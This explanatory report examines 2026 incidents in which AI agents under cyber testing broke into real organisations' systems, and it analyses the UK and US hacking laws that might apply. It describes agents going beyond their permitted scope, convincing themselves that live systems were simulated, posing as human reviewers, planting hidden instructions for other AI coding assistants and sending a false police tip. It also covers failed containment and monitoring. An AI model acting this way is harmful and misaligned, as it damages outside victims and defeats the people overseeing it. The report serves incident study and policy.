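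Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for traces of internet use, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic says this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The result is reassuring, though it relies on one Claude model's judgement of what others had done.

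Anthropic did find less severe cases in its reviews. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes an October report in which the company disclosed attempts to get into or interfere with American federal, state and local government sites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

| Model | When it acted | Deepest access | When Anthropic told the organisation |
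|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January | Administrator control of a machine | After the discovery in August, and by 9 September |
| Opus 4.7 | Between April and July | Live user records | 27 July or later |
| Mythos 5 | Between April and July | A security vendor's live database | 27 July or later |
| Internal research model | Probably June, a date mentioned in its reasoning | One organisation's files and application | 27 July or later |

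The organisation attacked in January went at least six months without being notified. Anthropic has not dated the other break-ins individually, but it places the earliest of them in April, so at least one more organisation went nearly three months. Almost all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incidents. It identified all three on Friday 24 July and sent notices on Monday 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and they might never have found out if Anthropic had not searched.

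Victims of other developers' models depended on the same chain of events. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it informed the other developers concerned in late July. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that OpenAI, Meta and finally Google made their own disclosures, Google in mid-September. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May.

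### What Claude believed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Claude had been told that there was no internet access and had, "arguably reasonably", taken real systems for simulated ones. By September, the company had concluded that the models' biased reasoning (a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish a task) had also contributed. Anthropic now regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

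If Claude made an honest and reasonable mistake, most of the blame falls on whoever left the connection open. If it dismissed good evidence, its training, in which Irregular had no part, also comes into question.

Most of the evidence comes from Mythos 5. Early in the run, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that everything was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas during the run the model had clearly reached that conclusion about 1% of the time.

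Some of the gap in this comparison may reflect the false statement that there was no internet, rather than a fault in Claude. The copies saw each item without the earlier context, so they had not just read that statement.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Anthropic edited the transcript just before Claude committed to the package, to make the internet look more obviously real. In about 88% of reruns, Claude then said that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped Claude from uploading the package as it had originally. Even with that line, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

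That looks like indifference to a known risk, which is close to what lawyers call recklessness in a person. Anthropic is more cautious about whether Claude was insincere. It found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Tools for reading the model's internal activity suggested unspoken doubts, but the company calls those results inconclusive.

Further proof that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, but a notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate at which the model engaged with it from about 69% to 23%. A direct instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero. The July explanation is still fairly convincing for this model, because a clear sentence about scope would probably have prevented the attack.

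Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle has made its task impossible. It chose the other version because employees found it more usable and safety tests showed only a small decline. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake made on imperfect information. It had already reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models, which weakens any argument that the behaviour was wholly unforeseeable, although its tests before release had not revealed anything this severe.

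Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check part of this analysis. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

Two METR reports from the autumn cover matters other than the break-ins. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's November study examined the use of AI in Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this study is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

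### Who controlled what

Irregular built the test environments and chose the fictional company names. It says it normally checks whether a name belongs to a real company, but missed this one through "human oversight". Anthropic wrote the prompts, supplied models without their usual safeguards and ran the software in which the abort command failed. It admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Anthropic believes either company could have prevented the incidents by checking the internet connections beforehand or watching the logs during the tests.

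It is less clear whether Anthropic or Irregular was the operator. Anthropic says it regularly runs such tests before a release, and Irregular says it runs evaluations for its customers. The AI Incident Database lists both as deployers in the PyPI case. The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says that in the test with the wrongly chosen name, the model received the internal addresses of its target, while Anthropic says that none of the four prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, because a prompt can give the target's addresses without forbidding the model to access other systems.

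Irregular's account is otherwise thin. It traces the disclosed incidents to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic describes three different scenarios in July and another challenge in January. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Woodward, the Surrey professor, objecting that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He is right, and the distinction matters because each organisation Claude entered has its own losses and its own claim to be notified.

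Irregular also says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. This rarity explains why they were hard to spot, but it is less reassuring given that the firm runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. Lahav told Bloomberg that the firm fixed the fault the same day. But the early Opus 4.6 found the same route to the internet in January that the research model used months later, so the fault had existed for months before it was fixed.

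In early August, Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would not tell Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) whether any victim was considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch. Irregular and its customers do not seem eager to blame each other in public. Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo says in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* that the firm has lost no clients.

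### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic resumed outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models in August under new conditions, which it set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to the conditions, and says it follows them itself.

By default, tests must now run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. Evaluators should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that each challenge has a solution. Prompts must state which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment that may be false. A monitor with access to the scope must watch each run and end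 it if the model goes outside it.

Isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new containment process. Irregular may not want to keep this restriction, because it argues that some tests need controlled internet access to resemble real attacks.

The other rules would have helped less consistently. Checking beforehand that a challenge has a solution would not have caught the machine that shut down after 24 hours or the one that Claude itself disabled. Instructions about scope also seem to become less effective after a few turns. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped 90% of the time, but when the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10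 and 34 hours.

Newer models seem to need less oversight. In a test that Anthropic published in November, Mythos 5 misused resources outside its permitted environment in 25.8% of scenarios, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). The rate for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series was between 0.6% and 1.6%. Even at those rates, a typical evaluation with thousands of runs would produce many incidents for the sandbox and the monitor to stop.

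## The UK AI Security Institute's test and the Computer Misuse Act

On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI's public admission, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a cyber evaluation in which agents had open internet access. AISI, the British government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, set seven models a hacking challenge on two cyber ranges (simulated networks built for practice attacks) and ran it 122 times over four days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents went outside the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

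Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models stayed within the test. The rate for Mythos 5 may be somewhat inflated because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up.

AISI kept these agents apart from its own systems but deliberately connected them to the internet, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. They therefore did not have to escape from anything to get online. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Nobody told the agents which uses of the internet were forbidden, because it was not clear to AISI that models with safety training needed such instructions. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) was most surprised by the lack of any network sandboxing,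 though the agents' behaviour was no surprise at all.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. By 25 July it had a public warning in the Hugging Face intrusion, although OpenAI had not meant its agents to have such access.

### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding recounts in *UK Cyber Test* that an agent running on Mythos 5 searched the web for terms from the fictional network and by coincidence found two real developers and a software project. It wrongly concluded that the simulated network would download and run the project's next release. The project was on GitHub, a code-sharing platform where anyone can propose a change for the project's maintainer to accept or refuse. The agent proposed a plausible bug fix with malicious code hidden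 in it.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) names the project as myNetwork and reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malware. The agent kept pressing for approval, then used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the code and found it safe. It also emailed both developers under invented names and left hidden instructions meant to make other people's AI coding assistants run its code. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his conclusion until he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malware. The maintainer refused the change.

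*Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of how to contain autonomous AI, credits Demir and the maintainer with preventing harm. AISI likewise admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

Some of the agents' code did run on outsiders' machines. Demir's test briefly let the agent run commands inside his isolated environment, though it obtained no credentials there. In another run, Mythos 5's code ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's automated service for updating software components. AISI found no sign that it got any further. GitHub suspended the account responsible, and the agent appealed while posing as a human. GPT-5.6 Sol did less. According to OpenAI's account in CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, it tried to recover accounts with access tokens that another agent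 had left on GitHub, and turned to a server holding malicious code, which did not work.

A mistake in the prompts explains only part of this. Some agents on the harder range received the prompt for the easier one, which prohibited the intended way in. They therefore had reason to think no permitted solution existed, much like the agents facing ExploitGym's unsolved tasks. But agents with correct prompts behaved the same way in other runs.

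### AISI's response

AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that later that day AISI disabled access to the models for all its users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber threats, and others. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages.

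AISI told GitHub about the incident before publishing its account on 4 August. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had approached. AISI also began checking its past evaluations and planned an independent review by METR. Its account does not mention the police.

AISI discovered the problem within about three days, whereas Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for months, but nobody was monitoring AISI's runs as they happened. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that all the summer's incidents shared this failure: "You just don't test without monitoring." Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment reasonable practice but agreed that AISI should have had live monitoring from the start. AISI is now introducing it, along with tighter control of internet access.

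### The three main offences

Britain's main law against hacking is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer "to perform any function with intent to secure access" to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. Section 3 applies to someone who "does any unauthorised act in relation to a computer", knows it is unauthorised, and either intends to impair a computer or its data or is reckless about doing so. Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the environment, a country's economy or national security.

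| Section | What the person must know | What the person must intend or risk | Whether harm must follow | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The access is unauthorised | Must intend to get access; recklessness is not enough | No | Two years |
| 3 | The act is unauthorised | Must intend to impair a computer or data, or be reckless about it | No | Ten years |
| 3ZA | The act is unauthorised | Must intend serious damage or be reckless about it | Yes, or a significant risk of it | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |

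### Who causes the computer to act

Only a person can commit these offences. In British statutes, "person" includes companies but not computer programs, so a prosecutor would have to show that a human or an organisation caused what the agent did.

This is probably the easier element to prove. An agent's commands run because someone started the program, gave it a goal and connected it to a network. AISI did all three in its test, and so did OpenAI in its own, though OpenAI had tried to restrict the connection. Sections 3 and 3ZA also state that doing an act includes causing it to be done. The case would be weaker against a developer that, like Anthropic here, supplied the model but did not run it.

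A court would have little ground for accepting an operator's argument that the agent caused the intrusion by choosing the target. English courts accept a similar argument about people. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who handed over a syringe of heroin had not caused the drug to enter the body of an adult who freely injected it. That ruling rested on the principle that the law holds adults responsible for their own decisions, which it does not do with software.

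The agents' acts were fairly clearly unauthorised at Hugging Face, where they used stolen credentials, but this is less clear for GitHub. Under the Act, access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who does. GitHub lets anyone open an account and propose a change, although it confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to ordinary emails but not to a flood of them sent to disrupt it. By the same reasoning, GitHub's consent to proposed changes would not extend to malware. Demir's case is more unusual because he ran the suspicious code deliberately, but agreeing to test a program does not imply agreeing to let a stranger control it.

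### Knowledge, and where recklessness is enough

Under section 1, the person must know that the access is unauthorised at the time they cause the computer to act. When AISI's staff launched the runs, they intended the agents to break into a simulated network that AISI controlled. OpenAI's staff likewise intended its agents to attack ExploitGym's test targets. Both organisations were entitled to permit that access. The Act does not require an intention to enter any particular computer, so it would cover someone who sent out an agent to break into whatever it could find, but an intention to attack one's own test network does not count as an intention to attack someone else's.

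As far as the published accounts show, no human knew of the intrusions while they were happening. A prosecutor might point instead to the agents' written reasoning, which differed between the two incidents. OpenAI's agents acknowledged that their conduct was outside the task. Mythos 5 seems to have treated its surroundings as real at some points in AISI's test and as part of the exercise at others. A human tester who honestly believed that myNetwork belonged to the range would not have known that the access was unauthorised, and so would not have committed the section 1 offence.

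But a court would more likely consider what the people involved knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute about automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer of the trading software had known. That software followed fixed rules, so its behaviour was far easier to foresee than an agent's. A court that took the same approach to the 2026 incidents would examine what staff knew, and they apparently lacked the relevant knowledge.

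English courts treat people as knowing something if they suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July is good evidence of carelessness, but not of deliberate avoidance. A prosecutor would need to show that someone suspected the agents would enter outsiders' systems and chose not to check, and no such person appears in OpenAI's account.

The position would change if an operator discovered an agent inside someone else's system and let it continue. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man accidentally set his mattress alight, noticed, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and done nothing about it. A court could apply this reasoning to an operator from the moment the operator learned of an intrusion. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, and OpenAI began stopping its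 own runs before it connected them with Hugging Face, so neither seems to have knowingly let an intrusion continue.

Recklessness in English law means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it, as the House of Lords held in *R v G* (2003). Staff at either organisation might have been aware that an agent could damage an outside system. Under sections 3 and 3ZA, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the person must also know that the act is unauthorised. Someone who knows that an agent is about to alter a stranger's server and ignores the risk of damaging it can therefore be guilty, but not someone who only ignores the risk that the agent will access such a server.

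Section 3 otherwise fits the Hugging Face intrusion fairly well, because agents modified a private code repository and the company had to rebuild machines. In AISI's test, it fits best where Mythos 5's malicious code ran, in Dependabot's containers, provided the code at least risked impairing a computer or its data.

Section 3ZA would be much harder to use. Malicious code in one open-source project would not normally threaten a country's economy or anyone's health. The agents' control of Hugging Face's servers came closer to that threshold, since tampering with a widely used model could affect many businesses. But Hugging Face found no altered public models, and a prosecutor would have to prove a significant risk of serious damage.

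### Failed attempts and foreign computers

The maintainer's refusal would not have protected a human attacker from liability. A person commits the section 1 offence by causing a computer to do something with the required intent and knowledge, even if they fail to gain access. Section 3 does not require actual impairment either. Prosecutors would therefore rarely need to charge an attempt, which in English law means going beyond mere preparation with the intention of committing the full offence. An attempt would also be harder to prove under section 3, because recklessness about the impairment would no longer be enough.

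The Act can apply even when the accused or the target computer is outside the United Kingdom. It requires a "significant link" with the part of the United Kingdom where the case is brought. For sections 1 and 3, it is enough that the accused was in that part when acting, or that the target computer was. AISI is based in London, so the Act would probably apply to its staff even though GitHub is an American company and Demir was studying in Texas.

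OpenAI's staff would be harder to prosecute in Britain if they ran the test from the United States. A prosecutor could rely on a target computer in Britain, if there was one, or on the Act's application to British nationals abroad whose conduct is also an offence where it takes place. A British engineer in California could therefore be prosecuted in Britain, but only with the same proof of knowledge, which this case lacks.

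### Whether the Act reaches a government body

British courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), holding that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind the Crown in state prisons. The Computer Misuse Act has no provision making the Crown liable. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology at the time of the test (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). A prosecution of the department would therefore probably fail before the court considered the mental element.

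The presumption does not generally protect civil servants from liability for crimes they commit themselves. They might rely on section 10 of the Act, which exempts conduct that other legislation authorises. This is why the police and intelligence agencies can hack lawfully under warrants, but no statute gives AISI that power. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko has proposed amending a cybersecurity bill now before Parliament to deal with statutory powers for AISI. It adds that the department AISI belonged to no longer exists.

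Prosecutors also have some discretion. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, addresses the public interest in its guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*. AISI's quick disclosure and public purpose would count in its favour.

### Careless release as a possible gap

Two days after OpenAI's admission, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out a likely gap in the Computer Misuse Act. Section 1 requires an intention to get unauthorised access, which OpenAI does not appear to have had, according to the firm's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence.

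The firm discusses only section 1 by number, but sections 3 and 3ZA leave the same gap because, although they cover recklessness, they still require knowledge. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it to commit one of these offences. This could apply to a developer that expects criminals to use its agent. It is of little use when an agent breaks in by itself, because if no human has the necessary knowledge, nobody has used the program to commit an offence.

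The present law also gives operators a reason not to monitor their agents. An operator that watches closely may learn of an intrusion and become criminally liable if it hesitates to stop them, while one that never looks is safe unless a prosecutor can prove that it suspected an intrusion and chose not to check. Mishcon de Reya expects that the next organisation in OpenAI's position will find it harder to plead ignorance of the consequences. That may well be true in a civil claim, but publicity alone will not make operators that never look liable under the Computer Misuse Act, because being able to foresee an intrusion is not the same as knowing about it.

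A new offence would be difficult to draft. If it covered every system that could cause harm, it could apply to ordinary security tools and the publication of open-weight models. It might also discourage evaluations like AISI's, which find dangerous behaviour before a wider release. Martin is wary of legislating after each incident and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may be enough for failures in testing. These objections are weaker against a narrow offence, such as running an agent with hacking tools and open internet access while nobody monitors it. Such an offence would punish a choice people made before the test began, so a court would not have to attribute knowledge to an agent.

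### The state of reform

The reforms under discussion would mostly narrow the Act. Security researchers sometimes enter systems without permission to find weaknesses, and the Act gives them no general defence. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, complains in *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue* that governments have been reviewing the law since 2021 without changing it. He and colleagues proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would create a defence for legitimate security work.

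Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026) reports that the government committed in December 2025 to reforming the Computer Misuse Act. It also sets out a defence proposed by the CyberUp Campaign, which represents security professionals. A defendant would have to show, among other things, that the benefits of the work outweighed the likely harm and that they had taken all reasonable steps to reduce the risk. AISI could make a good case on the benefits of its test, but it would struggle to show that it had taken all reasonable steps, since it let agents use the open internet with nobody watching.

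The campaign favours the model of Portugal, which last year began protecting researchers who act in good faith. Portuguese law makes some allowance for unforeseen overreach, but researchers must report weaknesses immediately and must not install malware. An operator whose agent planted malicious code would find it hard to qualify for this protection.

The government announced in the 2026 King's Speech that it would reform the Act through a National Security Bill. It promised to help security professionals and to create orders restricting the behaviour of cybercriminals, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the heads of two policing agencies pressed for these orders in July, after a prosecution over the hacking of London's transport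 authority. Such orders are aimed at people likely to offend deliberately. None of the published proposals would make it a crime to carelessly lose control of an agent.

The separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does deal with agents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment, tabled on 19 October, that is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, explains in *Cyber security* that ministers could gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller objects that an organisation cannot lose oversight it never had. This might matter in a case like AISI's test, where AISI had no live oversight of its agents. But AISI did lose control of them, so the clause as Miller describes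 it could still apply to a similar incident at an organisation the bill covers. The clause is about gathering information and would not create a hacking offence.

### The Budapest Convention and the EU directive

Two international instruments offer another possible way to hold a company liable. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, binds both the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU's Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems sets similar minimum rules for EU members and no longer applies in Britain. Both require states to criminalise intentional access to a computer system without right. The directive requires this only where the intruder gets past a security measure, which describes the break-in at Hugging Face better than the attempt to talk a maintainer into accepting malware. Neither instrument requires states to punish failed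 attempts at access, so British law goes further here.

Article 12 of the Convention and Article 10 of the directive require states to be able to hold a company liable when someone in a leading position commits an offence for its benefit. The same applies when a leader's lack of supervision or control made it possible for someone under the company's authority to commit an offence for its benefit. Under the Convention, a state may choose criminal, civil or administrative liability.

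The wording about supervision seems to describe what went wrong in 2026. OpenAI restarted its tests without understanding what its agents had been doing, and AISI ran agents on the open internet without live monitoring. But both provisions depend on an offence by a person. The Convention specifies a "natural person", meaning a human being, while the directive refers only to a "person", which might include a contractor company but hardly a program. The offence also requires intention, so poor supervision of an agent is not an offence if no human meant to enter the system. A recital confirms that the directive does not impose criminal liability on someone who did not know that the access was unauthorised.

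The requirement of benefit is another difficulty. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI ran the test for its own benefit, but the intrusion spoiled the results and exposed the company to claims. The directive would not make AISI liable even if Britain were still bound by it, because its definition of a legal person excludes public bodies exercising state authority.

The provisions would matter if a junior employee saw an agent enter an outsider's system and knowingly let it continue to benefit the company. English courts have traditionally attributed a crime to a company only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" had the guilty state of mind, though Parliament has been widening that rule to include senior managers. Under the provisions, the company could be liable for poor supervision even if only the junior employee knew.

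Both instruments set minimum standards, so states are free to go further. Britain has already made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery and fraud, unless they can show they had suitable procedures. Those offences also depend on a person having committed the underlying crime. To cover the incidents of 2026, Parliament would have to drop that condition and make organisations liable for failing to control agents they were running, even if no human intended the break-in.

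## The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so a prosecution over the July intrusion would most likely use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1986, and it is now section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Like the British Act, it requires a person with a guilty state of mind, but it also lets victims sue, which the British Act does not.

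The CFAA protects almost any computer connected to the internet. A "protected computer" includes one used in interstate or foreign commerce, and it can be outside the United States if its use affects American commerce.

### The offences that could apply

Subsection (a)(2) covers people who obtain information from computers they have no right to enter. Subsection (a)(5) contains three offences involving damage.

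| Provision | Act | Mental element | Harm required | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access | The access must be intentional | None, beyond obtaining information | One year, or five if, for example, the aim was commercial advantage |
| (a)(5)(A) | Causing the transmission of a program, code or command | The transmission must be knowing and the damage intentional | Damage | Ten years if the damage has a listed consequence, such as $5,000 of loss |
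| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | The access must be intentional and the damage reckless | Damage | Five years if there is a listed consequence |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | The access must be intentional; none for the damage | Damage and loss | One year |

"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The agents changed a private code repository at Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines afterwards, so a prosecutor could probably prove damage. For the copied customer datasets, (a)(2)(C) fits better because it covers obtaining information and does not require damage.

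Only (a)(5)(A) does not require access. It can apply to someone who sends out malicious code without personally entering the target, but only if they intend the damage. The people at OpenAI and Anthropic who started the tests knowingly sent commands to their own systems, and nothing published suggests that they wanted to damage anyone else's.

### Whether switching off safeguards is enough

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that a company could be liable under (a)(5)(B) for running a hacking agent without its safeguards. It suggests that giving a highly capable model a hacking task, with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet, could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk.

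Recklessness in (a)(5)(B) applies only to the damage. A person must first intentionally access a computer without authorization and then, as a result, recklessly cause damage. A hacker who deliberately enters a hospital's network to look around and carelessly crashes it commits this offence. When OpenAI switched off the safeguards, before its agents had entered Hugging Face, it may have recklessly created a risk of unauthorised access, but the CFAA has no offence of reckless access. The software developer Laurie Voss also points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they* (2026) that even the offences aimed at carelessness require intentional access.

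If reckless access were an offence, there would be evidence to support a charge. Voss points to two results in the May paper on ExploitGym, which had co-authors from OpenAI. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had captured the other 90 through weaknesses other than the assigned one. When the researchers switched OpenAI's production filters back on, the filters blocked the agent before its first action in 88.2% of runs and stopped every attempted exploit. OpenAI therefore had reason to know that its agents strayed from their instructions and that its safeguards worked. Still, using the wrong flaw in a test target is a much smaller departure than breaking into another company.

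Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* compares the test to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, which is not in itself a crime. The comparison is fair for the safeguards, but it is less helpful to OpenAI on containment. A crash test takes place on a closed track, whereas OpenAI had learned days before the intrusion that its test environment had a gap in its containment.

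Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision about safeguards, including the risks and who approved it. Such a record could show that a company took care, but it could also prove that it knew about the risk.

### Authorisation and leaked tokens

The agents clearly lacked authorisation when they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. It is less clear whether they lacked it when they used leaked user tokens, because the tokens were valid and the platform accepted them.

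The leading case on authorisation is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by using information they are allowed to access for an improper purpose. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. Because the officer was allowed to use the database, he had not broken the CFAA.

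Public websites have no such gate. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had automatically collected information from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". But a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

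Under *hiQ*, an agent may read a public dataset even if someone accidentally left a token in it. But finding the token does not give the agent the owner's permission to open private files with it, just as finding a house key does not give anyone permission to enter the house. A defendant could argue that the gate was up because the platform let the agent in, but the agent would still lack the owner's permission.

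The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supports this view. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Facebook users had willingly shared their credentials with Power Ventures, but the court held that Facebook could withdraw the company's access. An account owner's consent may therefore not be enough to authorise access, and an accidental leak is a much weaker basis than consent. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the same court upheld the conviction of a man whose associates had used a current employee's password to enter his former firm's database.

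The legal position would be different if the owner had published the credential for anyone to use. A similar issue is in dispute in the case of Tim Burke, a journalist whom prosecutors indicted in 2024 for allegedly using credentials without authorisation to obtain unaired Fox News footage. According to Voss, Burke's lawyers say the credentials came from a demonstration the service had posted publicly. None of the published accounts suggests that the Hugging Face users meant to share their tokens.

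The application that Modal's customer left open required no login, so the agents were probably authorised to send it ordinary requests, but taking control of the container went well beyond that. A court might call this exceeding authorised access, which is enough for (a)(2) but not for (a)(5)(B) or (a)(5)(C), because those offences require access without any authorisation.

### The Morris worm

*United States v. Morris* (1991) is the older case that most resembles the 2026 incidents. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. On 2 November 1988 he released it from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. The worm entered computers through flaws in two common programs, through trusted connections between machines and by guessing passwords.

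Morris had tried to keep the worm from drawing attention by making it check whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. Administrators could have blocked it by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Each affected site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with it.

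A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of (a)(5), which applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused damage and a loss of at least $1,000. Morris appealed, arguing that the government also had to prove he intended the damage. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. It relied partly on the fact that Congress had replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 because it did not want to punish people who stumbled into someone else's files by mistake.

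Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorisation, since he had legitimate accounts on some of the network's computers. The court rejected this because he had not used the two flawed programs for their intended function, and had designed the worm to reach computers where he had no account. The court left in place his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

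Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* because the worm spread and caused damage without further direction from its creator. The comparison is fair, since Morris did not select each computer, could not control the worm after releasing it and did not want the machines to crash. He was still found guilty, so an operator cannot escape liability merely because nobody approved each of an agent's actions.

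The comparison fails on intent, the point that mattered most to the court. Morris wrote his program to break into other people's computers and deliberately released it onto a network of them. He wanted the intrusions and was surprised only by their scale and effects. OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to break into test targets. The cases would be more alike if Morris had tested the worm on a closed laboratory network and it had escaped through an unknown flaw. On the court's reading, he would not then have intended to access anyone else's computer, even if he should have foreseen the escape.

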